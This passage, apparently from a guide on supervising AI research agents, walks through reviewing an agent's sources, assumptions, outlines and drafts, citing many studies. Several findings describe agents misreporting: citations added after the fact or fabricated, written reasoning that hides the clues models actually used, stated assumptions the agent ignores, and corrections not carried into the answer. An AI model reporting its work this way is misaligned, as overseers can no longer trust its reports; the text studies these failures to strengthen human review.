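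Three days before the delivery date, DEWR emailed Deloitte about several broken links in the footnotes, listing them under "formatting issues". The email doesn't connect these links to the invented references, and they may have been harmless. But an exit criterion like Fagan's, requiring the author to replace or explain every dead link before the report moved on, would have made someone find out what each link was supposed to lead to. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) acknowledged that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

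Deloitte also maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings. If so, the findings did not depend on the invented references, and a reviewer who checked only the sources behind the findings would have missed them. It would also suggest that somebody added at least some of the invented references to support existing text. Deloitte gave this kind of explanation for a separate report for a government in Canada. According to Fortune (2025), it told reporters that AI had not written the report but had been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". A source list drawn up before the writing would not have contained references added this way.

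### What has to wait for the draft

Language models can add citations after writing a claim, even when nobody asks them to. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document influenced the claim. A model may answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a document that agrees, which makes the citation correct but not faithful.

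When a claim agrees with the document it cites, comparing the two can't show whether the model used the document or relied on memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) proposes a test in which the researcher replaces a value throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and has the model answer again. If the model reports the false value, it used the passages, and if it reports the original value, it relied on memory.

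Khan and Bhuyan (2026, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*) compared a language model with three search agents further trained to give correct answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one in seven citations was unfaithful, and the training did not reduce the rate. They tested question answering, and the rate may be quite different for long reports.

If a citation is unfaithful, changing the source list won't necessarily change the draft, even when the cited document supports the claim. The official may reject the 2019 battery study and still find the study's price in the briefing, because the agent reproduced it from memory and cited a newer article about batteries. To catch this, the official can search the draft for figures from rejected sources. They can also compare the draft's references with the approved list and ask about any additions. That comparison would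 also catch references that somebody added during the writing, as in the Canadian report.

The agent can also misreport a good source. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a report that said the UK's competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The report cited the authority's page on the case, which gives the date as 3 November. That page would pass all five checks on the source list, because the agent introduced the error later, when it wrote the sentence.

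Such errors may be the most common kind. Hirsch and colleagues traced unsupported sentences in finished reports to their origin in three systems. In one of them, AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors arose in the agent that assembles the final report. In the other two, all of the errors arose in the agents that write the chapters or the final report. The study covered only 20 research questions, and its automatic labels matched human ones for 76 percent of sentences. It also counted only errors of citation and support, so it didn't measure the harm from missing or outdated sources. Still, the results suggest that even a perfect source list would leave most citation errors in place.

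The source review makes these errors easier to find because the official already has the copied passages. For each claim the draft's conclusions depend on, the official can compare the numbers, dates and conditions in the draft with those in the passage. If the transit authority measured a range of 180 kilometres in winter and the draft gives 180 kilometres without mentioning winter, the official can spot the omission in seconds.

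## Reviewing assumptions and open questions

The source list in the bus briefing reveals the misreading of "cost" only after the agent has searched, whereas a list of assumptions would have revealed it before the search began.

When an agent finds a gap, it can fill it with a stated assumption or leave it to the official as an open question. Stating an assumption keeps the work moving, but the official may read it too late or not at all. An open question is harder to overlook, but it takes up the official's time, and an agent that asks forty of them has handed back much of the work.

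### When to ask and when to assume

In most cases, the agent should ask a question when the answer would change the work and the agent can't find it itself. Otherwise, it should make an assumption and report it.

"Cost" meets both conditions because its meaning affects the searches, the outline and perhaps the recommendation, and only the official knows what they had in mind. The size of the bus fleet also affects the briefing, but the transit authority probably publishes it, so the agent should look it up. Rounding prices to the nearest thousand affects almost nothing, so the agent can do it and mention it.

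It isn't always obvious which missing details would change the work. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and scored the resulting reports against the original questions. One question asked about a drug that controls bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, an open-source agent called DR Tulu shifted its report towards patients who cough up blood, and the score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another question asked how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. Removing "moderate-to-severe" left the score at a perfect 1.0, so asking the user about severity could not have raised it.

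On average, scores fell most when a question lost a limit on its scope, such as a place or period, or when a generic word replaced a technical term. Leaving out preferences, such as the format or the criteria for a comparison, usually lowered scores less. The word "cost" has features of both groups, since it is a criterion for comparing buses and a generic word where the official needed a precise one.

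The agent may not know in advance whether it can find an answer either. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search existing records for a missing detail or ask a person. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the chance that a single search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

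*p*α(1 − α)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*)

The numerator is the probability that the answer is there, that the first *k* searches miss it and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that the first *k* searches fail, whether or not the answer is there.

For instance, the city's purchasing rules might specify how to compare vehicle costs. If the agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such a rule exists, and each search would find it 60 percent of the time if it does, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success. The next search's chance drops to 17 percent after one failure and 8 percent after two, so the agent should probably ask by then.

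In the model, the agent can continue unaffected work while it waits for an answer, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. The bus agent, for example, could collect figures on winter range. Having more such work can make it worthwhile to ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while the agent is busy. Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly and that the agent knows *p* and α, but a real agent would have to guess both.

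### What an entry should contain

A usable entry gives the assumption, the main alternative and what would change if it were right. For the bus briefing, the agent might write, "I take 'cost' to mean the purchase price of a bus. It could also mean the total cost of buying, charging and maintaining the bus over its working life. In that case I would need to search for running costs, and the recommendation could change."

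The alternative matters because purchase price is a natural reading of "cost". An official who saw only the first sentence could easily approve it without thinking of running costs. From the last sentence, the official can see that this entry deserves more thought than the one about rounding.

The agent can turn the entry into an open question by asking which of the two meanings the official wants. That is much easier to answer than "What do you mean by cost?", which leaves the official to think of the options. Just telling a model to ask doesn't reliably produce good questions. In the experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information.

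*ClarEval* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for code to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to reach the sorting order. CodeLlama sorted the list by ID in ascending order, without asking or mentioning that it had made a choice.

The official's answers belong in the same list, since whoever reviews the outline and the draft will need them. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal version for programmers. An agent that needs advice submits a "Consultation Request Pack", and the person's reply goes into a version-controlled record. The paper does not report a trial of this proposal.

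### Ranking the entries

Intelligence analysts have long used a similar exercise, the *key assumptions check*. They write down the premises behind a judgement, including unstated ones. For each premise, they ask how confident they are in it and whether the judgement would still hold if it were false.

The official can also use those two questions to rank an agent's assumptions, by multiplying doubt by consequence. For doubt, the official can borrow the scale from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), in which the agent rates how much a request leaves open. A score of 0 means the request allows only one correct solution, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. Consequence can run from 0, for no effect on the briefing, to 10, for a possible change in the recommendation. The scores below are invented.

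| Assumption in the bus briefing | Doubt | Consequence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cost" means purchase price | 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 |
| The bus routes will stay the same | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| The official wants prices to the nearest thousand | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Winters will be about as cold as in the past ten years | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |

The rounding of prices has the highest doubt but comes third, because it would hardly matter if the agent were wrong.

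The ranking depends on the agent's estimate of its own doubt, which is likely to be the least reliable number in the table. An agent that had never considered lifetime cost might rate its doubt about "cost" at 0.1. The product would fall to 1.0, and the entry would drop below the one about bus routes. The official should therefore read every entry with a high consequence score, however sure the agent seems. The official can also correct the consequence scores better than the agent can, because they know what the city has to decide.

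### IDRBench

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested in *IDRBench* whether asking questions improves research reports. They took 100 detailed research requests, each with an existing report, and used a language model to shorten the requests by between 10 and 90 percent. The existing report served as the target, representing what the user wanted, including preferences cut from the shortened request.

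Seven models worked on every task twice, once on their own and once with permission to ask the user questions. They could ask one or two questions at a time, once during planning, up to three times during research and once before writing. GPT-5.1 played the user. It could see the target report but was told to give only general guidance and not to reveal the text.

The researchers scored how closely each new report matched the target by averaging five measures, each with a maximum of 100. One measure compared the two reports as a whole, three compared them by sentence, paragraph and longer passage, and one checked how well the new report covered the points in the original request. Permission to ask raised the average score by 6.39 points (95 percent confidence interval 5.09 to 7.82). Across the 700 pairs of runs, the score rose in 74.4 percent, fell in 19.9 percent and changed by no more than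 half a point in the rest.

All seven models improved on average. Gains ranged from 3.37 points for GPT-5.1 to 10.96 for Llama-4-Maverick, which still had the lowest score. Asking more often did not reliably produce larger gains. Grok-4.1-Fast asked about once per task and gained 7.97 points, while Qwen3-235B asked about three times per task, gained 5.71 points and did worse on 31 of its 100 tasks.

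An agent can waste an opportunity to ask in several ways. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a test of coding agents, treats noticing a gap and asking a targeted question about it as separate abilities. An agent that does both well can still use the answer poorly, for instance by giving a minor preference a whole chapter. But some of the 19.9 percent is probably due to chance, because an agent rarely writes the same report twice. Feng and colleagues did not measure how much scores vary between repeated runs, so it is hard to say how many reports the questions themselves made worse.

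They also compared the stages, using two models and 30 of the tasks. In the runs limited to one stage, the system made the model ask at that stage instead of letting the model decide.

| Stage at which the model could ask | Llama-4-Maverick | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 73.7 |
| Planning only | 62.3 | 75.8 |
| Research only | 57.7 | 75.3 |
| Writing only | 55.2 | 74.3 |
| All three | 63.2 | 78.4 |

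Questions during planning brought nine-tenths of the gain from asking at every stage for Llama-4-Maverick, but less than half for Gemini-2.5-Pro, where the later questions seem to have added something new. Planning questions brought a larger gain than research questions for both models, even though the research stage allowed three rounds of questions and planning only one. Asking at every stage did best, but it is harder to tell why because that setting also allowed the most questions. With 30 tasks and two models, the half-point difference between planning and research for Gemini-2.5-Pro may be due to chance.

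The simulated user probably makes questions look more useful than they are in practice. It had a finished report to consult, so it always had a preference to give, and the researchers graded the agent against that same report. A real official may not have decided what "cost" should cover until the agent asks. Feng and colleagues tried to measure the effect in two ways. Scores stayed about the same when the simulated user saw only a summary 10 to 20 percent as long as the report. In a trial on ten tasks, answers from two people raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score from 71.3 to 76.8, compared with 78.4 for simulated answers. That is encouraging, but ten tasks is a very small sample.

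The shortened requests are also artificial, because people who write brief requests don't start with a long one and delete parts of it. The score measures how well the report fits what the user wanted, not whether it is true. In the bus briefing, for example, a clarifying question would settle what "cost" means, but the report would still rely on the manufacturers' brochures.

### Whether agents ask without a reminder

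The workflow in IDRBench prompted the agents to consider asking a question at each stage. Agents without this prompt ask much less often. Wen and colleagues tested DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools on questions from three benchmarks. To decide what to remove from these questions, they first studied how three junior researchers had reworded their own questions after an unsatisfactory answer.

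When scope, technical terms and preferences were all removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 percent of runs, depending on the benchmark. The other two agents asked in at most 2 percent. In 48 to 93 percent of runs, depending on the agent and the benchmark, the agent showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Scores against the original questions fell by 26 to 65 percent.

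The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, so a reviewer who checked only the citations would have seen nothing unusual in these reports.

Stating an assumption did not help the agents. In three of four comparisons, reports with a stated assumption lost more than reports by agents that had not noticed a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents tend to notice the most serious gaps and miss the mild ones, which would make the reports with assumptions look worse. The agents also worked alone, so nobody corrected their assumptions. A stated assumption can improve the report only if someone reads it in time to change the work, so the result supports reviewing assumptions early rather than omitting them.

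The study did not cover OpenAI's or Google's own deep research products, which may ask more often. But the pattern also appears in other kinds of agents. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests and reports that agents tend to invent a value they need for a tool but don't have, instead of asking for it.

### Evidence from coding agents

Several tests of coding agents measure the effect of asking questions more precisely, because a program either passes its tests or fails. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used a version of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, with information left out. A single agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 61.2 percent of the problems. The share rose to 69.4 percent when one agent looked for gaps and another wrote the code. This system asked most of its questions about complex problems. A person who delegates research can similarly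 have one agent list the gaps in a request before another starts work.

The later paper *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this method still often misses necessary questions because it relies on the model to decide whether to ask. CONTRA instead looks for a wide range of possible questions and then discards the unnecessary ones. In a comparison its developers ran across four coding agents, with a limit of five questions, CONTRA achieved the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones.

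For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 programming and database tasks, each missing three to five pieces of information, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person questions. When the researchers supplied all the missing information, the four models solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When the models had to decide what to ask, the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39 percent, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 5 percent. On programming tasks, no model solved more than 10 percent.

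These success rates make the problem look worse than it is in ordinary work. The researchers kept only tasks that an agent could not complete without resolving every gap, so one missed question was enough to fail. The share of gaps that a model asked about is probably a better guide. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks and 35 percent in the programming tasks. Nearly half of its questions on the database tasks and about three-quarters on the programming tasks were not about any of the gaps. The ask-or-assume rule would have filtered out many of those questions if the model had been able to apply it.

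Agents that ask for missing information may ask too late for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete tasks and supplied the missing information at different points. In one set of tasks, agents that never learned a missing detail about the goal succeeded 40 percent of the time, counting the best of three attempts. The rate was 78 percent when the detail arrived 10 percent of the way through the work and 50 percent when it arrived 30 percent of the way through. By 70 percent of the way through, supplying the detail made no difference.

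Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs, such as which data source to use, stays useful until about halfway through a task. But in the same set of tasks, providing it at the 10 percent mark raised success by 13 percentage points, while providing it at 30 or 50 percent raised success by only 3, so the case for waiting looks weak in those tasks.

In a separate experiment, the agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, with its first question coming 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, with its first question coming 50 percent of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. What the official means by "cost" is part of the goal, so an agent that asked about it halfway through the briefing would already have done most of its searches for prices.

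### Assumptions the agent doesn't notice

An agent can list only the assumptions it is aware of making. When the bus agent reads "cost" as purchase price, nothing in the request contradicts that reading, so the agent may not realize it has an assumption to report. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites a benchmark in which search agents detected factual errors more easily than ambiguous names. An error can conflict with what the agent finds, while an ambiguous word makes sense under each reading.

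Some gaps also become visible only during the work. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description. HiL-Bench was designed to use gaps that appear during the work, so the difference is probably smaller for most requests. Still, the official should ask for an updated list after the search. The bus agent might not realise that depot ownership matters until it has read how much building work the chargers need.

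The official can find some unnoticed assumptions without relying on the agent's list. The official can underline the words in the request that the conclusion depends on, such as "cost" and "replace", and have the agent define each one. The definition of "cost" would expose the misreading even if the agent had never thought of it as an assumption. The official can also have the agent plan the same task three times from scratch. If two plans compare prices and one compares lifetime costs, the request is ambiguous. Agreement between the plans proves little, though, because all three could share the same misreading.

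The agent's searches can also contain signs of its assumptions. Wen and colleagues traced the words in each search to the user's question, earlier searches or documents the agent had read. When the question lacked details, more of the words came from none of these, which suggests that the agent was filling the gaps from its training. They propose using the share of such words as a warning sign. In the bus briefing, the agent's first searches include the word "purchase", which the official never wrote.

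### Stated reasons and real ones

An agent may also report an assumption and then not act on it. It could write that "cost" means lifetime cost, because that sounds sensible, but keep searching for purchase prices. Or it could say that it chose purchase price because the city sets its budget annually, when the real reason was that purchase prices were easier to find. The official would then spend time discussing a reason that had no influence on the work.

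In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added clues about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a clue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a more hopeful result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When a clue was so complex that the models had to work through it in writing to use it, they nearly always revealed that they had used it. Choosing a meaning for "cost" takes no such work, so it is probably closer to the simple clues that models often didn't mention. Both studies used models that have since been replaced, and neither tested assumptions in research tasks, so the rates may not apply to a current research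 agent.

The official can avoid much of this uncertainty by comparing the assumption with what the agent does next. Once the official has changed "cost" to lifetime cost, the agent's next searches should cover electricity, maintenance and battery replacement. If the agent still searches only for purchase prices, it has not applied the correction, even if its list of assumptions has been updated.

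For a high-consequence assumption, the official can also have the agent plan the task again under the alternative. If the plan stays the same when "cost" means lifetime cost instead of purchase price, it doesn't depend on the stated assumption, and the official should find out what the agent is actually comparing before approving more work.

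## Reviewing the proposed structure, and whether the agent keeps to it

By the time the bus agent proposes an outline, the official has changed "cost" to "lifetime cost" and the agent has searched again. The source list now includes running costs from two cities and a study of depot charging, but the briefing may still make little use of them. The agent could give even a good charging study just one sentence in a section on range, and neither the source list nor the list of assumptions would show that. The outline is the first output that shows the official how the agent plans to use its evidence.

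The most serious fault in an outline is usually a missing section, such as the one on depot charging. Without it, even good sources on charging will probably not affect the recommendation.

An outline can also contain the right parts in the wrong proportions. The agent might give four of the ten pages to range because it has twelve brochures on the subject, and only half a page to running costs. Running costs are especially likely to get too little space because the material on them came from the second search, and Zhan and colleagues found that agents make less use of documents they retrieve late.

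The section headings and their order can presuppose the conclusion. Suppose the headings are "Benefits of electric buses", "Overcoming the barriers" and "Timetable for replacement". An agent that follows this outline has no section in which to conclude that the city should keep its diesel buses, because the headings present every objection as a barrier to overcome. An outline can also be biased against electric buses, for instance if the agent plans to give its verdict on price before it mentions running costs.

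### Headings with claims and evidence

Bare headings hide most of these faults. Suppose the agent proposes "Costs", "Range and reliability", "Emissions" and "Recommendation". The official might notice that charging is missing, but there is little else to object to. The same outline is much easier to judge if the agent adds the length of each section, its main claim and the evidence for it:

| Section | Pages | Claim | Evidence |
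|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 2 | Over its working life, an electric bus costs the city more than a diesel one | Tender prices, running costs from two cities, battery price from 2019 |
| Range and reliability | 4 | An electric bus can cover any of the city's routes on one charge | Twelve manufacturers' brochures |
| Emissions | 3 | Electric buses would cut the fleet's emissions | National report on vehicle emissions |
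| Recommendation | 1 | The city should wait until bus prices fall | The section on costs |

The advice to wait "until bus prices fall" suggests that the recommendation still depends on the purchase price, even though the heading "Costs" looks like a response to the official's correction. The official can also see that the agent has gone back to the old battery price and has ignored the transit authority's winter measurements in its claim about range. If charging needs two pages, they have to come from another section, most likely the one on range.

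As with the assumptions, the official can ask whether each claim would change the recommendation if it were false. If some routes are too long for an electric bus in winter, the city may need more buses or extra chargers, so the claim about range matters a great deal. The exact cut in emissions probably matters less, and three pages on it seem too many. The official can then list what the recommendation depends on, including charging, and look for a section on each item.

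If the official asks for claims this early, the agent may write that electric buses cost more and then look for support for that claim instead of testing it. A bare heading leaves the answer open. Asking for the outline only after the source review helps, because the agent then has evidence to base its claims on. The agent can also state what would change each claim, such as a current battery price well below the 2019 one. The official then approves the question and the evidence for each section, and treats the answer as provisional.

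### How well people repair a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gives some idea of how much a person's review improves a plan. The experiment analysed the work of 248 crowd workers who used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights. The agent wrote a numbered plan for each task, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated service. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was correct.

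Of the participants, 121 could add, delete, reword or split steps before the agent started, while the other 127 had to accept the plan as it was. About half of each group could also correct the agent's actions as it carried out the plan. The researchers graded the plans from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered every requirement with all necessary details. Most results below are ranges because the people who could correct actions did slightly better or worse than those who couldn't.

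| Task | The agent's plan | Plan quality without review | Plan quality with review | Correct results without review | Correct results with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two trades in one step | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Credit card payment | Lacks a step to look up the full card number | 3.0 | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| Television repair | Has an unnecessary last step | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
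| Alarm | Correct | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Flights | Correct | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

Review clearly helped with only one plan. In the currency task, the agent could perform only one action per step, so it made the first trade and skipped the second. Splitting the step would have fixed this, but few participants did so. Review made no significant difference to the credit card plan, and it made the repair plan slightly worse.

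The three correct plans also became worse, partly because a plan that starts at 5, the top of the scale, can only go down. But in the alarm task, the edits also led to significantly fewer correct results. Every checkpoint carries the risk of such a *false correction*, a change that makes sound work worse.

Many participants seem not to have noticed the flaws. Among those who had to accept the plans, 79 to 97 percent said they trusted each flawed plan, depending on the task and the group. One participant who could edit the plans admitted leaving most of them alone because "they looked fine".

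Across all tasks, the agent got the right result for 1.8 percent of low-quality plans (grades 1 and 2), 59 percent of middling ones and 66.7 percent of the best. This comparison mixes different tasks, so it is weaker evidence that a good plan matters than the figures suggest. Most of the low-quality plans came from the currency task, which was bound to fail unless someone split the step. The trip to Japan lowers the figure for the best plans, because the agent usually chose an unsuitable itinerary despite a correct plan. The results within each task are a better guide, and they show a small gain in one task and a small loss in another.

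The experiment may be a poor guide to the official's chances. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old. Current models probably write better plans, so a reviewer's changes would be more likely to damage sound work. On the other hand, the crowd workers were checking someone else's errands in an unfamiliar format, while the official knows the city and has to live with the recommendation. The flaw in the currency plan also broke a formatting rule from the tutorial, whereas forgetting that buses need chargers would be an error of substance. Even so, the alarm task suggests that the official should change the outline only for a reason they could write down next to the change.

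### Plan approval at Atlassian

Professional engineers also approve most of the plans they see, at least at Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) reports on two months of use of HULA, a coding agent built on GPT-4. HULA reads the description of a task in Jira, lists the files it would change and proposes a change to each. An engineer can edit the list and the plan, or give further instructions and ask for a new plan. HULA writes the code once the engineer approves.

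Engineers tried HULA on 663 tasks. It produced plans for 527, and engineers approved 433 of them, or 82 percent. HULA then wrote code for 376 tasks, but engineers submitted only 95 of the results for review by colleagues. Of these, 56 became part of the company's software, which is 59 percent of those submitted and 8 percent of the original 663 tasks.

The high approval rate is therefore weak evidence about the final result. Some plans may have had faults that nobody could see until the code existed, or HULA may have written poor code from sound plans. Some engineers may just have been trying out the tool. No group worked without the plan review, so the deployment can't show whether the review helped.

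The engineers' survey answers suggest that they approved some plans they doubted. Of 109 users surveyed, 71 percent agreed that the files HULA identified were relevant to the task, but only 41 percent agreed that the planned changes matched the task description. The survey asked for a general opinion instead of a rating of each approved plan, so the 41 percent and the 82 percent aren't directly comparable. It may also be reasonable to approve a doubtful plan when the code takes little time to produce and the engineer can discard it, but a ten-page briefing takes longer to judge.

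The researchers had also tested HULA without human review on 369 completed Atlassian tasks, and on average it identified only 30 percent of the files that needed to change. The engineers rated different tasks, but the result shows that a list can look relevant and still omit most of what it should contain. Similarly, the missing section on charging is easy to overlook in the bus outline because every heading is relevant to the decision.

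Fourteen of the engineers surveyed complained that it was hard to return to an earlier stage and change it. The official may also notice a fault in the outline only when reading the draft, so they should be able to reopen the outline after it's approved.

### Whether agents keep to a plan

Approving an outline doesn't force the agent to follow it. The outline is only one of the texts the model takes into account, along with search results, notes and half-written sections. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the agent got 235 of 717 tasks wrong despite having a perfect plan, nearly always because it filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

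In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely coding agents keep to a plan. They analysed 21,120 trajectories in which four language models tried to fix real software problems. The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code and check the change. The researchers compared it with seven other settings, in which they removed the plan, left out a step, added steps, changed the order or repeated the plan during the work.

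Their measure of compliance combines three numbers. *Coverage* is the share of planned steps that the agent takes at all, and *order* is the share that it takes in the planned sequence. *Fidelity* falls when the agent adds kinds of steps that are not in the plan. It is the number of planned steps divided by the number of different steps that the agent either planned or took. The overall score is

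(coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

The same formula works for an outline. Suppose the official approves five sections, including one on charging, and the agent then omits charging and adds a section on government subsidies. Coverage and order are both 4/5, fidelity is 5/6, and the score is about 0.81. The score is fairly high even though the missing section could reverse the recommendation, because the formula weights all sections equally. The official still has to check which section is missing.

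All four models fixed more problems with the standard plan than without a plan. Removing the plan made only a small difference for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which followed much of the same routine without instructions. Liu and colleagues think the models learned such routines in training and fall back on them. When the plan put the reproduction test after the code change, Devstral-small still mostly wrote the test first. A research agent may also have a usual way of arranging a report, so the official should probably check most carefully the parts of the outline that depart from it.

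An incomplete plan generally did more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did only slightly worse with no plan, but notably worse with a plan that left out the reproduction test. DeepSeek-R1 did especially badly with incomplete plans, though much of its loss came from writing commands in the wrong format. These results are a reason to check outlines carefully before approving them. If an approved outline omits charging, the agent may take the omission as an instruction and leave out a topic it might have covered without an outline.

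Following the plan more closely didn't always help. Each model had between 4 and 16 problems that it reliably solved only without the plan. In those cases the plan required a reproduction test, and the model wrote a faulty one, then kept changing the code to pass it. Liu and colleagues therefore advise against training agents to maximise compliance. In the briefing, if the agent finds that a current battery price makes electric buses cheaper over their lifetime, it should abandon the approved claim about cost and report that it has done so.

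Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. Measured compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others, so the benefit can't have come entirely from fewer skipped steps. The researchers think the reminders kept the agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders. A reminder takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth trying in research tasks too, although the study tested only programming. Its plans were also general routines that the developers supplied, and an agent may respond differently to an outline that a person has just approved.

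Many software projects keep a file of standing rules for coding agents, such as how to name things or where to put tests. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 621 versions of such files with 6,541 changes that agents made in 268 projects. Agents followed the rules more often than not overall, but the rules split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed.

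Some of that split may come from how the rules were checked. A language model wrote the script for each rule, and the researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two of ten tests and another script largely agreed with it. That is a low bar, and a faulty script could make it look as if agents always ignored a rule. But if the split is real, an official can't check a few of the approved points and assume that the agent treated the others the same way.

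### When the search changes but the answer doesn't

Even if the agent's searches change after the official corrects "cost", the agent may still answer the original question. Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *STEERSEARCH*, call this failure *answer-target anchoring*. In their example, a user asks which team Louis Dunbar played for, and the model finds that it was the Harlem Globetrotters. The user then interrupts to ask how many countries the team has played in. An anchored model may look up the number and still answer with the team's name.

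The researchers tested small models trained to search with Search-R1, a method in which the question never changes. On four sets of multi-step questions, a model with 3 billion parameters answered 34 percent correctly when it received each question whole. When the researchers split the questions into parts and interrupted the search with each new part, it answered 11 percent correctly. A newer model with 4 billion parameters dropped only from 41 to 37 percent. Training on interrupted searches raised the scores on the interrupted questions to 31 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model and 45 percent for the newer one.

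Not every wrong answer was a case of anchoring, and these models are far smaller than those in commercial research agents. The interruptions were follow-up questions, whereas the official is correcting a mistake. The newer model's smaller loss suggests that the problem may be mild in a current agent, but it would be hard to spot in the bus briefing. The agent could search for running costs, cite them accurately and write two good pages about them, then advise the city to wait because electric buses cost too much to buy. The official would find the error only by comparing the recommendation with the corrected question.

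### Comparing the draft with the approved points

The official can guard against these departures by keeping a short list of what they approved. After the outline review, the agent writes down the approved points, including every correction, and the official confirms the list. For the bus briefing, it might include these four:

| Approved point | What the official checks in the draft |
|---|---|
| "Cost" means lifetime cost | The recommendation compares lifetime costs, not purchase prices |
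| Depot charging has its own section of about two pages | The section covers the chargers, the grid connection and the building work |
| The claim about range rests on the transit authority's winter measurements | The draft gives the winter figure and compares it with the city's longest routes |
| The 2019 battery price is out of date | Neither that price nor a total based on it appears |

The list should be short enough for the agent to reread before it writes each section, like the reminders in the coding experiment. Each point also needs to be specific enough that a draft could fail to meet it. "Treat costs fairly" is too vague, because almost any draft would meet it.

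When the agent delivers the draft, it names the passage that meets each point, and the official reads that passage to check. The recommendation is a sensible place to start, because an agent that has gone back to the original question is most likely to show it there. The official then checks every point on the list, since the agent may have followed three and ignored the fourth.

The agent should report any departure from the approved structure and explain why. If it dropped the section on charging because the city already has chargers, the official may well agree. If it gives no reason, the official can send back only that section, along with the point it missed. An official who accepts a new claim about cost should update the list of approved points, or the improvement will show up as an error in the next comparison.

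*AppLooper*, a system designed by He, Liang and Liang (2026), uses a similar routine for software development. The owner of an application confirms its requirements before work begins. A separate agent then tests each new version against only the requirements and feedback that the owner has explicitly confirmed, and gives no verdict if the evidence is insufficient. If the final version changes, the owner must accept it again.

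The paper also cites an analysis of real coding sessions, in which 91 percent of the misunderstandings that developers and agents eventually resolved needed an explicit correction from the developer. The analysis found misunderstandings by looking for developers' objections, so a high figure was almost inevitable. It also couldn't count the misunderstandings that no developer noticed, which are the ones a written list is most likely to reveal.

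## How many checkpoints to set, and where

Before reading the bus briefing, the official may stop the agent three times, once each to review its assumptions, sources and outline. Each review takes time even if the agent has made no mistake. Whether a review is worth that time depends on how often the agent makes serious mistakes and how much harm they would do if nobody caught them.

### The break-even rule

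One example is the review of the source list, followed later by a final check of the draft. The table gives illustrative values, with all demands on the official's time in minutes.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *e* | Chance that the source list has a serious fault | 20% |
| *d* | Detection rate at the checkpoint | 70% |
| *m* | Chance that the final check misses the fault | 40% |
| *F* | Rework if the final check finds the fault | 90 |
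| *L* | Loss if nobody ever finds it | 600 |
| *f* | Cost of fixing it at the checkpoint | 10 |
| *r* | Review time, including any waiting | 8 |
| *a* | Chance of a false correction if the list is sound | 5% |
| *h* | Cost of a false correction | 20 |

With only a final check, the average cost of a fault is

(1 − *m*)*F* + *mL* = 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 600 = 294 minutes

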